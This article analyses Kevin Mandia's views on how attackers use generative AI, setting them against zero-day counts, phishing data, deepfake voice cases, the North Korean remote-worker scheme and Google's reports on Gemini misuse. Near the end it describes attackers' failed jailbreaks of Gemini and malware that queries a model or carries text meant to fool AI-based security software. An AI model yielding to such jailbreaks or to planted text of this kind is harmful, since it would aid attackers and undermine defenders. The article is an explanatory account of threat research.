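# Kevin Mandia on how attackers are using generative AI

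## Mandia's background and his first assessments of AI in attacks, 2023 to 2024

Kevin Mandia is an American cybersecurity executive who founded Mandiant, a company that organisations hire after a break-in to find out what happened and remove the attackers. He ran it until May 2024 and now heads Armadin, which sells AI-driven attack testing. In 2024 he called the effect of generative AI (models that produce text, code, images, audio or video) unknown and expected defenders to gain more from it than attackers. By 2026 he was warning that attackers had the advantage.

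Mandia's standing on the subject comes from investigating computer break-ins. He told the FBI's *Ahead of the Threat* podcast, in an episode aired on 6 November 2024, that he studied computer science, joined the US Air Force and started in computer security at the Pentagon in 1993. He had wanted to do "blood-and-gut forensics", but someone at the Air Force Office of Special Investigations pointed him towards computer crime, and he investigated break-ins there until he left the service in 1998. He started Mandiant in February 2004 on the premise that breaches are inevitable and that a company that responds to every breach that matters will know what attackers are doing.

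Google bought Mandiant for $5.4 billion in 2022, a figure from CRN's *Kevin Mandia On GenAI Threats, Joining Up With MDR Vendor Expel*, a trade-press interview from later in 2024. By the end of May 2024, Mandia was signing his articles as a strategic advisor to Google Cloud. His statements that spring drew on a caseload that *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Venables and Mandia, 2024) put at more than 1,170 intrusion investigations in 65 countries over the previous year. The sample was skewed because, as Mandia pointed out, clients tend to hire Mandiant for cases too big to handle alone.

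### How an intrusion unfolds

An intrusion usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker gathers information about a target's people, systems and weaknesses. The attacker may then get in through social engineering, which means deceiving people. Phishing is social engineering by message, spear phishing tailors the message to one target, and voice phishing uses the phone. Attackers can also exploit a software flaw, which is called a zero-day if the maker has not yet released a fix and an n-day if the flaw is public but the victim has not patched it. Or they can log in with a stolen password. Multi-factor authentication is mainly meant to prevent this by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code.

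Once inside, attackers collect more passwords and move from machine to machine, often with the same administrative tools that the victim's staff use, until they reach valuable data. Spies copy it and keep quiet, while criminals copy it, encrypt the originals, or both, and then demand money. Investigators call the time between break-in and discovery the dwell time. Many organisations rehearse the whole sequence by hiring specialists, known as a red team, to attack them.

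Generative AI could help at any of these steps. A model can summarize public information about a company, write a lure in a language the attacker does not speak, search code for flaws or draft malware. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task with little or no human direction, might run several steps in a row. A claim that attackers "use AI" is therefore vague unless it specifies which steps the AI helped with.

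### Mandiant's assessment in 2023

In August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Mandiant published *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited* (Cantos, Riddell and Revelli, 2023). Mandiant judged that attackers made limited use of AI in intrusions, mostly for social engineering. It had tracked attackers' interest in AI since 2019, and most of the use it had found was in propaganda campaigns rather than intrusions. Those campaigns used generated profile photos, images and news presenters.

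Mandiant had little evidence that attackers were using generative AI in intrusions. It had signs that APT43, a North Korean espionage group, had logged on to widely available language models, but could not tell why. Its analysts had seen sellers on underground forums advertise access to language models, and some criminals use altered voices and video in payment fraud. Still, they expected generative AI to make attackers with few skills and little money more capable, much as ready-made attack toolkits had.

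Mandiant's senior analysts were blunter in the press. Sandra Joyce, who led its intelligence arm, said in Dark Reading's *Cyber Defenders Lead the AI Arms Race for Now* (2023) that the company had not responded to one incident in which AI played "even a minor role, as far as we know". John Hultquist, its chief analyst, said in ITPro's *Mandiant says generative AI will empower new breed of information operations* that many estimates of how attackers would use AI were "speculative and not grounded in observation".

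Mandia himself said little about attackers and AI in 2023. In *Want to respond better to the evolving threat landscape?*, Mandia (2023) summarised his keynote from that April's RSA Conference, a large annual security gathering. He covered zero-days, espionage, dwell time and educating company boards, and mentioned AI only as something Google Cloud was adding to its security products.

In September he spoke at the mWISE conference, shortly after attackers had reportedly talked their way into MGM Resorts through a company helpline. He told the audience to assume that their employees would fall for such tricks, according to the analysts in SiliconANGLE's *Keynotes at mWISE signal optimism for cybersecurity* (2023). He was hopeful about AI, and one of those analysts, Rob Strechay, took his message to be that it would make good security analysts great. SiliconANGLE's *Navigating the cybersecurity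 maze* (2023), an interview from the same event, also only paraphrases him on AI, as saying that it could transform security, but it quotes him directly on his worry about China.

### The May 2024 keynote

Mandia came to AI's effect on attackers at the next RSA Conference, on 6 May 2024, and he came to it by way of zero-days. Defenders used to find ten to fifteen a year, he said in the keynote, RSA Conference's *The State of Cybersecurity* (2024). In 2023 they had found 97, in the products of 31 vendors. He then listed some theories about why:

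- Defences have improved, so attackers need zero-days to get in.
- Attackers have more money to spend on finding them.
- AI may be helping attackers find flaws faster.
- Vendors are shipping bad software and not trying hard enough to patch it.

Mandia gave AI one sentence in the list, beginning with "maybe". He allowed that some combination of these explanations might be at work, but he favored a fifth: "Cyber intrusions are paying off." Spies get the information they came for, and criminals get their money.

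In the written version, which Google Cloud published on 30 May, Mandia called AI's impact "the big unknown factor right now". He expected attackers to benefit from AI, but thought it could give defenders the advantage. He offered no figures for either claim, so both are best read as hunches, and he acknowledged the uncertainty.

In the same article he reported that 38% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated had begun with an exploit, whereas from 1998 to 2019 spear phishing had been the most common way in. An exploit can use either a zero-day or an n-day, so the 38% doesn't show how many intrusions began with a zero-day. A year earlier, in *Move, Patch, Get Out the Way*, Sadowski and Charrier (2023) had found that n-days were among the most common ways into the ransomware and extortion victims Mandiant dealt with.

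Phil Venables, then Google Cloud's chief information security officer, made a much firmer statement in his summary of an on-stage conversation with Mandia at the same conference. He wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that malicious actors "are using AI to find vulnerabilities and launch zero-day attacks" (Venables, 2024). He cited no case and did not attribute the statement to Mandia, who himself said "maybe" that week.

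### Why he expected defenders to gain more

CRN interviewed Mandia after he joined the board of Expel, a company that watches customers' networks for attacks. When asked whether generative AI would help attackers or defenders more, he said defenders and gave two reasons.

One was data, since defenders have access to their own and can apply AI to it at scale. In his 2023 column he had similarly counted an organisation's knowledge of its own network among its advantages. The other was training. At the Pentagon in the 1990s he had spent two years paging through log files, with nobody to ask when he saw something interesting. He said AI would pick out the suspicious entry and explain why it was suspicious, so newcomers would become useful much sooner.

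Both reasons are sensible and neither is decisive. If AI turns a novice defender into a competent one, it may do the same for a novice attacker, which is just what Mandiant had forecast in 2023. The data advantage also shrinks once an attacker has stolen the data; Cantos and colleagues described how intelligence services could run machine learning over stolen material to choose targets. And Mandia supplied a counterweight himself. In the same interview he said attackers get "unlimited shots on goal", while defenders find it very hard to play perfectly every day. A technology that makes each shot cheaper helps the side that can afford to miss. (He was also speaking as a new director of one defence company and an adviser to another that sells AI security tools. That doesn't make him wrong, but it belongs in the scales.)

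### Why AI use is hard to see

He then said that it is "almost impossible to know when AI is being leveraged in an attack", which matters more for judging everything else. He did not explain why, but the reason is probably that investigators work from what an attacker leaves behind, such as log entries, malicious files, messages and network traffic, while the attacker mostly uses a model beforehand, on their own machines. An exploit runs the same way whether a person or a model found the flaw, and a fluent phishing email may come from a model or from someone who writes well. Malware that contacted a model while running would leave traffic, but investigators cannot count on such exceptions.

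This makes it hard to say confidently how much attackers were using AI. Joyce reported no incidents involving AI, but qualified this with "as far as we know." Attackers may have hardly used it, or they may have used it at their desks, where Mandiant didn't see it. The companies that run the models are better placed to tell, because they can see what their users ask for.

Mandia then said he thought AI might be helping to find zero-days. "We found 105 last year", he said, compared with 10 to 20 a year in the past. He admitted that he didn't know whether AI was involved, only that "someone's finding more".

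Mandia's figure of 105 doesn't match Google's published count of 97 zero-days for 2023, which he had given in May. Google has since revised its count, but only to 98 and then 100. The nearest published number is 106, the count for 2021, so he may have mixed up the years. The difference of eight zero-days doesn't affect his argument, but how the yearly counts changed before 2023 does.

### The zero-day counts

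Google and Mandiant counted zero-days separately until they merged their analysis for 2023. Mandiant's *Zero Tolerance* (Sadowski, 2022) reported 32 for 2019 and 80 for 2021, and CPO Magazine gives Mandiant's figure for 2020 as 30. Sadowski and Charrier later revised the 2021 count to 81 and reported 55 for 2022. Google's *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) counted 25 for 2020 and 58 for 2021. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) raised the 2021 count to 69 and reported 41 for 2022.

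The merged figures for 2021 to 2023 come from Google (2024), and *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) summarises them. *Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracked 75 actively exploited zero-day flaws* (Paganini, 2025) and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) cover later years and revisions. GTIG is the Google unit that tracks attackers, and it includes Mandiant's intelligence analysts.

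| Year | Mandiant alone | Google alone | Merged count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 | – | – |
| 2020 | 30 | 25 | – |
| 2021 | 80, later 81 | 58, later 69 | 106 |
| 2022 | 55 | 41 | 62, later 63 |
| 2023 | – | – | 97, later 98, then 100 |
| 2024 | – | – | 75, later 78 |
| 2025 | – | – | 90 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so everything in the first four rows, bar a month, happened before capable language models were in wide public use. How much of the rise is that? Take Mandiant's 32 for 2019 as the start and the 97 for 2023 as the end, a rise of 65. By 2021 Mandiant alone had already counted 81, which covers 49 of the 65, or three quarters. That is a cautious estimate, because it leaves out whatever only Google had spotted in 2021. On the merged count as Google published it in 2024, the 2021 figure is higher than the 2023 one, and the entire rise came before ChatGPT.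 (The 2021 number seems to have come down since: Charrier and colleagues treat 2023, at 100, as the record. So "entire" may now be "nearly all".)

Mandia's baseline of ten to fifteen zero-days a year is fair for an earlier period. Mandiant analysed a little over 200 zero-days from 2012 to 2021. Subtracting those from 2019 to 2021 leaves roughly 60 for the first seven years, or about nine a year. But comparing that baseline with 97 obscures the fact that most of the increase happened between 2018 and 2021.

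The count still rose by more than half, from 62 in 2022 to 97 in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, and AI could have played some part in that. But it fell to 78 in 2024 and recovered only to 90 in 2025, while the models got far better. If AI had been the main factor driving the count, the fall in 2024 would be surprising.

The count is weak evidence either way about whether AI contributed, because it covers only zero-days that someone detected and then disclosed. Stone thought that better detection and disclosure, rather than more use of zero-days, explained most of the 2021 jump, and had some evidence for this. Vendors credited 20 separate finders, up from 10, and caught 17 zero-days in their own products, up from 5. Apple and Android had also begun to state in their security notices when attackers were already exploiting a flaw. Without that change, at least 12 of the year's 58 zero-days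 would probably have stayed unknown, which is over a third of the increase from 2020.

Many other factors affect the number of zero-days counted. Sadowski pointed to the growing amount of software, the market in which brokers sell exploits, and tighter security elsewhere that pushes attackers towards zero-days. The pandemic may have held down the 2020 figure and so exaggerated the rise that followed. Some attacks in 2025 chained three or more flaws together, so a single break-in added at least three to the total. Charrier and colleagues suspect that attackers have become better at hiding their work on browsers, which would lower the count.

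Mandia said "someone's finding more" zero-days, and Stone and Sadowski partly identified who. Of the 37 zero-days in browsers and mobile devices in 2023, they attributed over 60% to companies that sell spyware to governments, and they linked 12 of the year's 97 zero-days to Chinese espionage groups. These well-funded professionals may well use AI, but they were finding flaws before it could help much. Estimating AI's share of the total would require knowing how a decent sample of the flaws was found, and the tallies don't include that information.

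### Faster than the good guys

Near the end of the FBI podcast, Mandia observed that technology was accelerating with generative AI and that threats would stay right behind it. In his experience, he added, bad actors "can enable tech faster than the good guys can". (Most of what he said about AI in that conversation concerned fake voices and false identities. The description of AI as his "number-one fear" is co-host Jamil Farshchi's, not his.)

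This may be consistent with what he told CRN, even though it sounds like a reversal, because adopting a tool first is different from getting the most out of it. A criminal can try a new model the day it appears and lose nothing if it fails, whereas a bank has to test it, approve it and train people on it. The bank may still gain more eventually because it has the data. On this reading, Mandia expected attackers to move first and defenders to overtake them.

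Mandia never connected the two statements, though, and the podcast remark is hard to reconcile with Mandiant's own account of AI. In August 2023 Joyce had described defenders using AI every day while attackers were still experimenting. Either attackers had overtaken defenders in using AI over the next fifteen months, or Mandia was talking about technology in general, based on thirty years of watching it. The second seems more likely, since he mentioned no AI case in support.

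Mandia's best evidence for optimism in 2024 had little to do with AI. Median dwell time, the time attackers spend in a network before they are detected, had fallen in Mandiant's cases from 416 days in 2011 to 16 in 2022 and 10 in 2023. He conceded in the keynote that part of the drop from 16 to 10 came from handling more ransomware, which victims tend to notice. If attackers do adopt new technology first, the important question for defenders is how long they stay behind, which he did not estimate.

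## Phishing, cloned voices and false identities, 2024 to 2025

Phishing is the most obvious use of generative AI for an attacker because it is mostly writing. Bad grammar and odd phrasing used to give many phishing emails away, since criminals rarely use a spellchecker and often write in a second or third language. IBM's *With generative AI, social engineering gets more dangerous* describes how models remove those clues by producing clean prose in almost any major language. A model can also tailor each message to what is publicly known about the recipient, even across thousands of emails.

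It is hard to say how much volume this has added. In *Major Hedge Funds Targeted in Wave of Attempted Cyberattacks* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by Claims Journal, Vinod Paul, who runs a company that sells security and IT services to hedge funds, said that attackers who could once run targeted attacks on 50 organisations can now run them on 1,000. His numbers are round and he gave no source, so they are probably an impression rather than a measurement.

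Mandia has said little about AI-written email. CRN mentioned "more-convincing phishing emails" when summarising his views in 2024, but those are the reporter's words, and the article treats the point as common knowledge. Mandia did take phishing seriously. On the FBI podcast that November, he recalled that several ransomware groups used to target Mandiant almost every Friday and that he spent his weekends worrying about it, even though the company made its own email-security product and employed more than 3,000 people, all of them security experts by his account.

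### Email and phone calls in Mandiant's cases

Email phishing fell from 14% of intrusions in 2024 to 6% in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), the short version of its annual report on the break-ins it investigates. If AI had made phishing emails much more effective, one would expect that share to have risen. Voice phishing rose to 11% and became the second most common way in, behind exploits. It came first in Mandiant's separate figures for break-ins to cloud services, reported by SecurityWeek.

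| How attackers got in, 2025 | All intrusions | Cloud intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |

According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the overall shares cover only the investigations in which Mandiant could identify how the attackers got in. The share could have dropped from 14% to 6% without a fall in the number of cases only if the total had more than doubled in a year.

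*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) credits better automated defences for the decline. That fits, because an email filter can check where a message came from and where its links lead, and good grammar doesn't help a message pass either check. So AI may well have made phishing emails more persuasive to readers without getting many more of them past the filters, which phone calls avoid altogether.

Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, instead found that phishing was the most common way in among its own cases in early 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026). The two firms have different clients and their figures cover different periods, so Mandiant's 6% is not a global figure. It is still evidence against the view that AI-written email has transformed break-ins.

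### Deepfakes and watermarks

In May 2024, the week of his RSA keynote, Mandia discussed deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video imitating a real person) in Dark Reading's *Cybersecurity in a Race to Unmask a New Wave of AI-Borne Deepfakes* (2024). He didn't think deepfakes had "been good enough yet", but said "we are right before the storm of synthetic media hitting". The reporter paraphrased him as saying that AI would probably mass-produce more convincing ones within months. He described the danger as mass manipulation of people's "hearts and minds" in an election year, rather than break-ins.

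Mandia was pessimistic about detecting fakes. He asked whether any technology would ever be good enough to tell if two milliseconds of a ten-minute video were fake. (Two milliseconds is far shorter than a single frame of ordinary video, so he presumably picked the number for effect.) He foresaw an arms race between fakers and detectors, and said that "defense loses in an arms race". He gave no reason, but a fairly good one is that a forger who can get hold of a detector can keep adjusting a fake until it passes.

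He proposed instead to prove that genuine recordings are genuine. Creators would watermark their content, and meeting software such as Microsoft Teams and Google Meet would use unalterable metadata, signed files and digital certificates. To sign a file, the sender's software computes a short fingerprint of the contents and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. The recipient's software recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the signature. The certificate ties the key to a person or company. Changing two milliseconds of the video changes the fingerprint, so the check fails.

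Signing recordings addresses Mandia's example, since nobody has to spot the fake part. But a valid signature only shows that a file has not changed since someone signed it. The system can't show that an unsigned file is fake, and most recordings will be unsigned unless nearly everyone adopts it. It also doesn't help someone answering an ordinary phone call.

Mandia told Dark Reading that he had invested in Real Factors, a startup working on detecting AI-generated fraud. The investment gave him a financial interest in people worrying about deepfakes. But he also told a reporter that detectors will lose the race, which is some reason to think he meant it, since that claim would not help promote a detection startup.

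### How callers get past a help desk

By November 2024 Mandia was talking about fake voices as a way into companies. When Jamil Farshchi, one of the FBI podcast's hosts, asked him what would come after ransomware, he said his mind went first to how Mandiant's own red teams were breaking in. He then described an attack on the help desk, the staff who sort out employees' computer problems. It goes roughly like this:

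1. The attacker phones the help desk and pretends to be an employee who can't log in.
2. The person who answers, whose job is to help, hands over a one-time code or resets the login.
3. The attacker logs in and passes multi-factor authentication, because the help desk has just supplied the second proof of identity.
4. The attacker goes after the identity systems, meaning the software that decides who may log in to what. Whoever controls those can create accounts or take over other people's.

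Deceiving one person can do so much damage because of what attackers do next. Mandia said that once they get in, they usually compromise the identity systems, with widespread effects. Talos investigators found weaknesses in multi-factor authentication in 35% of their early 2026 cases, including cases where attackers registered new devices to accounts they had already taken over.

Mandia described all this as something he was seeing, and none of it requires AI. His comment about AI was a forecast that attackers would use "fake voice to trick help desks", which he thought would probably work until companies changed how they verify their employees.

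Farshchi then named the 2023 breaches at MGM Resorts and Caesars as cases where attackers had got past identity checks in this way, and went straight on to a deepfake video meeting. Farshchi did not say that AI was involved in the casino breaches, and there seems to be no public evidence that it was, though a listener could easily conclude so from the order of the examples. Many people have blamed both breaches on Scattered Spider, a loose group of young hackers. Randall (2026), in *How AI is enabling voice-based hacking attacks to become riskier*, says the group was among the criminals who used the phone tactic successfully before AI began to improve it.

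A cloned voice might not have helped them much. Mandia pointed out on the podcast that more attackers now operate from the United States, Canada and Britain, and they can usually make a convincing phone call in English. Help-desk staff at a large company also seldom know what a given employee sounds like. A clone should matter more when the victim knows the person being imitated.

### Cloned voices in a test and in real attacks

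Mandiant's red team had already tried voice cloning in late 2023, in an exercise described in *Whose Voice Is It Anyway?* (Astranova and Issa, 2024). The client agreed to let the team impersonate a member of its security staff. The team trained a model on recordings until the voice reached "a passable level of realism", then chose employees who were likely to recognise it and had useful access, and called them from a faked number.

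After some voicemail greetings, a security administrator answered, "Hey boss, what's up?" The caller blamed a problem with the company's remote-access software, which was believable because the supplier had just had a worldwide outage. The exercise ended after the administrator clicked through browser and Windows warnings and ran the file the team had prepared.

The test shows that the attack is feasible. It also qualifies Mandia's remark about six months later that deepfakes weren't good enough yet, since a "passable" fake was enough for a short phone call. He was probably thinking of video good enough to sway the public, which is much harder to fake.

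It is unclear how much the cloned voice contributed, because Mandiant reported one successful call and did not try the same story in an ordinary voice. The administrator said "boss" on answering, which suggests that the faked number may have contributed to the deception. The outage also helped. Mandiant sells these exercises, so it had a commercial reason to publish one that went well.

Criminals have used cloned voices and faces since. Ben Colman, who runs Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, recounts in *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) how fraudsters used deepfakes to steal $25.5 million from the engineering company Arup. In May 2025 the FBI warned that attackers were impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages, as a first step towards getting into people's personal accounts (summarised in Avatier's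 *Deepfake voice*). Two months later someone imitated Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, in messages to foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. A few of them replied, according to The Cipher Brief's *Deepfakes and the War on Trust*.

These cases differ from what Mandia predicted. The criminals who targeted Arup wanted a payment rather than a login. The people impersonating officials sent messages, which are easier to fake than a live conversation because the sender can redo them until they sound right.

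A wave of calls to Wall Street firms in the summer of 2026 would be closer to Mandia's forecast if AI was involved, but it is unclear how anyone knows that it was. Attackers tried to get into the hedge funds Point72, Citadel, Millennium and Two Sigma, along with several private equity firms. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the attack featured voice phishing, which Bloomberg described as criminals using "technology to mimic voices". *Point72, Citadel among hedge funds hit by AI vishing attacks* (Cohen, 2026) relied on Bloomberg's story but stated outright that the hackers used AI voice cloning.

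Two Sigma confirmed only an attempted voice-phishing campaign. TechRadar's *Top US hedge funds targeted by major vishing campaign* reports that Google's analysts tied the attacks to BlackFile, a group now called Redact, whose callers pose as IT staff. Callers can do this without cloning anyone's voice. In June, Google had described a similar wave of attacks on law firms and other professional services companies, and in some of those cases the impostors walked into the offices. The hedge-fund callers may have used cloned voices, but the only public evidence is one ambiguous sentence from anonymous sources.

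Survey figures are much higher. Kobie (2026), in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, reported in September 2026 that 41% of the corporate security chiefs surveyed by the research firm Gartner had faced AI deepfake attacks in the past year. Mandia's storm has arrived if that is roughly right, though the attacks did not necessarily succeed, and security chiefs, like investigators, have trouble telling whether AI was involved. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant, which sees the attacks that succeed, did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that human and systemic failures still lay behind the vast majority of intrusions.

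Mandia was right that deceiving people by phone would become a bigger problem, but so far there is much less evidence that cloned voices are the reason.

### North Korean remote workers

Employers, like help desks, have to decide whether strangers are who they claim to be. On the same podcast, Mandia said that security chiefs at a conference he had recently attended discussed companies hiring North Koreans by mistake. He had wondered, "How the heck does that happen?" He had assumed that his own company never hired people who hadn't come into the office, then learned that it probably did. He expected synthetic media to give North Korean applicants "a mask" to hide behind. This was again a forecast, and he did not say that he had seen an applicant use synthetic media this way.

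North Korea uses the scheme to get around sanctions. It trains programmers and sends them in small teams to countries such as China and Russia, where they apply for remote jobs under other people's names and send their wages home. *Thousands of North Korean IT workers have infiltrated the Fortune 500* (Gerut, 2025) cites a UN estimate that the scheme has earned $250 million to $600 million a year since 2018, so it was already bringing in large sums more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

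When a North Korean gets a remote job under a false identity, the company sends the work laptop to a helper in the United States, who keeps it running at home and installs software that lets the North Korean control it from abroad. Investigators call such a house a laptop farm. Christina Chapman ran one in Arizona and was sentenced to eight and a half years in July 2025. In *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months*, Gerut (2025) reports that Chapman looked after 90 laptops and helped the workers get 309 jobs, which paid them $17.1 million. The operation used the stolen identities of nearly 70 Americans.

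Much of what is known about AI's part comes from CrowdStrike, a security company that investigates these cases. Its findings and the other accounts Gerut collected are enough to roughly separate what the scheme needs from what AI adds.

| Step | How it works without AI | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Steal or rent a real American's | Invented identities in the thousands, altered photos |
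| Applications | Teams apply to many jobs at once | Polished profiles, tools for finding jobs and tracking applications |
| Interview | A hired American appears on camera while a North Korean feeds them answers | Changed faces and voices, suggested answers, solved coding tests |
| Laptop | A helper hosts it | Nothing reported |
| Daily work | A trained programmer does it | Fluent emails and chat messages, help with holding several jobs at once |

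Google has also caught North Koreans using its Gemini models for this kind of work. The least certain entry in the table is the use of AI to change a worker's face. CrowdStrike has seen the workers look for face-swapping apps and pay for deepfake services, and judged it "very likely" that they use live deepfakes in interviews. One attraction is that the same person can then interview for the same job several times under different names.

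Aidan Raney, an investigator who posed as a willing American helper, found how little of this is strictly necessary. He had video calls with three or four men who all said their name was Ben. They built him a LinkedIn profile, sent out applications and got him an interview, during which they typed answers into a notepad on his screen. A government contractor offered him $80,000 a year. Raney was to attend the meetings and keep 30% of the pay while a North Korean did the work. (He turned the job down.)

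The Bens edited Raney's photograph, but Raney himself was on the call, with his own face and documents, so a deepfake detector would have found nothing wrong with the interview. Mandia's signed video wouldn't have helped either, because it would have correctly certified that the call came from Raney.

AI probably helps mainly by letting each worker do more. Gerut mentions workers who hold six or seven jobs at a time. That would increase both the income and the number of companies affected, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

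The best-known statement about the scheme's reach comes from Charles Carmakal, chief technology officer of Mandiant's consulting business, not from Mandia. He said at the RSA Conference in spring 2025 that "hundreds of Fortune 500 organizations" had hired North Korean workers, according to CyberScoop's *North Korean operatives have infiltrated hundreds of Fortune 500 companies* (2025). He added that nearly every security chief he had spoken to about the problem admitted hiring at least one. Companies whose security chiefs discuss the problem with Mandiant may have hired more of these workers than most.

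"Hundreds" of 500 companies must mean at least 200, or 40%. DTEX, a firm that looks for insider threats, gave CyberScoop a figure of 7% of its customers, which it considers representative of the 2,000 largest companies. DTEX counted only full-time employees with privileged access, which may explain part of the gap, but 40% is more than five times 7%.

In August 2025 CrowdStrike reported that the workers had got into more than 320 companies in twelve months, a rise of 220%, which implies about 100 in the twelve months before. It had earlier counted 304 incidents for the calendar year 2024. Incidents and companies are different units and the periods overlap, but much of the jump seems to have happened by the end of 2024. Some of it may also reflect companies learning what to look for. Neither CrowdStrike's count nor Carmakal's estimate separates the hires that depended on AI from those that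 would have happened anyway.

Most of the workers do the job and collect the salary, which makes them hard to notice. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median dwell time for these cases was 122 days, compared with 14 for intrusions overall. Carmakal said that since about late 2024, a small share of the workers had turned to extortion after being dismissed. In one case, a supposed outside hacker sent a company a sample of stolen data. Mandiant recognised it from an investigation six months earlier as data that a suspected North Korean employee had taken.

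## What Google has recorded of attackers using Gemini, 2025 to 2026

Google runs Gemini, a family of AI models and the chat assistant built on them, so it can read attackers' requests, which people investigating breaches seldom see. Since January 2025, GTIG has published a series of reports on how attackers use Gemini.

Mandia had stepped down as Mandiant's chief executive eight months before the first of these reports, so the findings are Google's rather than his. He made his forecasts about fake voices and masked job applicants in 2024, so he can't have been citing these reports.

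### How GTIG connects accounts to attackers

GTIG was already tracking government-backed hacking groups through technical signals, including the infrastructure they use. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) explains that GTIG can match those signals to activity on Google's own products. When the signals match a Gemini account, analysts study the account's prompts, with some help from a language model.

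The match matters because many of the prompts look innocent, and GTIG treats them as suspicious based on who is asking. Chinese groups' requests resembled those of an IT administrator trying to save time, and anyone might ask about average salaries.

GTIG can therefore miss a criminal nobody has identified, who looks like any other customer. It also can't read prompts sent to other companies' models, which attackers also misuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. An attacker who runs a model on their own computer sends no prompts to any company.

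APT43, the North Korean group that Mandiant had noticed logging on to language models in 2023, shows how much difference seeing the prompts makes. In January 2025 GTIG reported that the group had used several public AI tools, including some for making realistic portraits, and had shown an interest in the North Korean nuclear issue, but it still described the purpose as unclear.

The January report also gives percentages without totals, so readers can't tell whether a group sent fifty prompts or fifty thousand. The percentages cover only the use that GTIG recognised, so a country whose hackers hide well will appear to use Gemini less than it does.

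### January 2025: quicker work and no new capabilities

GTIG found that hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini for research, reconnaissance, translation and help with code. This made them faster, but GTIG saw no sign of anyone developing novel capabilities. GTIG compared the models to ready-made attack toolkits, which give skilled attackers a framework and help beginners learn, much as Mandiant had predicted in 2023.

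Iranian groups used Gemini the most. APT42 accounted for over 30% of the Iranian hacking groups' use. It researched defence and policy experts, looked up publicly known security flaws, and produced phishing material, some of it tailored to a US defence organisation. GTIG saw more than 20 Chinese groups use Gemini to do reconnaissance on targets such as the US military, fix their scripts, and ask how to get further into networks they had already entered.

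GTIG found only three Russian groups using Gemini, and most of their use looked harmless. The exceptions included rewriting public malware in another programming language. GTIG wasn't sure why there was so little Russian activity, but suggested that the Russians might be avoiding Western platforms to escape monitoring, using Russian or locally run models, or preferring another Western company's product.

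Iranian groups were also the heaviest users of Gemini for influence operations, which are deceptive, coordinated campaigns to sway people online. They accounted for three quarters of this use. They used it to generate articles, translate texts, and rewrite them in a particular tone or to sound like a native English speaker.

This was closer to the mass manipulation that Mandia had worried about in May 2024. GTIG's best evidence on whether such campaigns work comes from a pro-China group it calls DRAGONBRIDGE, which had been using AI-generated news presenters since 2022. The generated videos did not attract significantly more engagement from real viewers. This is only one group, and a clumsy one, but its results are some evidence against what Mandia expected.

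### Failed jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to ignore its safety rules. The attackers in the January report put little effort into their jailbreaks. They copied them from the internet, added a request for something like ransomware, and sometimes sent the same prompt again when it failed. One group asked for a program to knock websites offline and abandoned the session when Gemini refused.

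GTIG reported that these attempts failed, but Gemini still gave attackers some useful help. Although it refused openly malicious requests, it helped with ordinary tasks, and attackers have many of those. For example, it gave one North Korean group short pieces of code that check whether a program is running on a virtual machine. Analysts often study malware on virtual machines, so malware that detects one can hide its malicious behaviour.

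Google's *AI risk and resilience*, a later look back at the same findings, uses slightly softer wording, describing the groups as "largely unsuccessful" at getting past the safeguards.

### Job applications from North Korea

North Korean groups used Gemini for reconnaissance, malware development, and job hunting. One group used it to draft cover letters and proposals from job descriptions and to research salaries, and asked it about jobs on LinkedIn. GTIG judged that the job hunting was probably part of the remote-worker scheme.

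The evidence for the link is circumstantial but good. The prompts alone would prove nothing, as GTIG acknowledged, but a government hacking group has few innocent reasons to write cover letters. GTIG also found suspected workers with accounts on AI writing tools, and one profile photo that closely resembled several different pictures online, which suggested that someone had altered it. (The workers had accounts with a company that hires people to train AI models, too.)

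### November 2025: malware that calls a model

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in November 2025, reported malware that sent its own requests to a model while running. Before then, GTIG had mostly described people typing questions into a model.

Security software can learn to recognise ordinary malware by the instructions it carries. PROMPTFLUX, which GTIG found in June 2025, carried a prompt and a key to Gemini's API, which programs use to send requests to the model. It was meant to request a disguised version of its own code from Gemini and save the result, so that security software would no longer recognise it. In one variant, the prompt called for a complete rewrite every hour.

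PROMPTFLUX was not ready for use. Its author had disabled the function that replaced the old code with the new, and the malware couldn't yet break into a device or network. It also depended on Google because it called Gemini, and Google shut down the accounts and other assets behind it.

GTIG listed five malware families with AI features:

| Malware | What it is | How it uses AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
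| FRUITSHELL | Remote-control tool | Carries text meant to fool AI-based security software | Real operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Program that installs itself behind a decoy | Asks Gemini to rewrite its code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Ransomware | Has a model write scripts as it runs | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Document thief | Asks a Qwen model for commands | Real operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Stealer of developers' login tokens | Uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to find more secrets | Real operations |

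Google wrote that attackers "are deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". Joyce, by then a Google vice-president, wrote more cautiously in her own article on the findings that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware. Her wording fits the table better. Three of the five families had appeared in real operations, but one of them, FRUITSHELL, only tries to fool other people's AI, so just two used a model during an actual attack.

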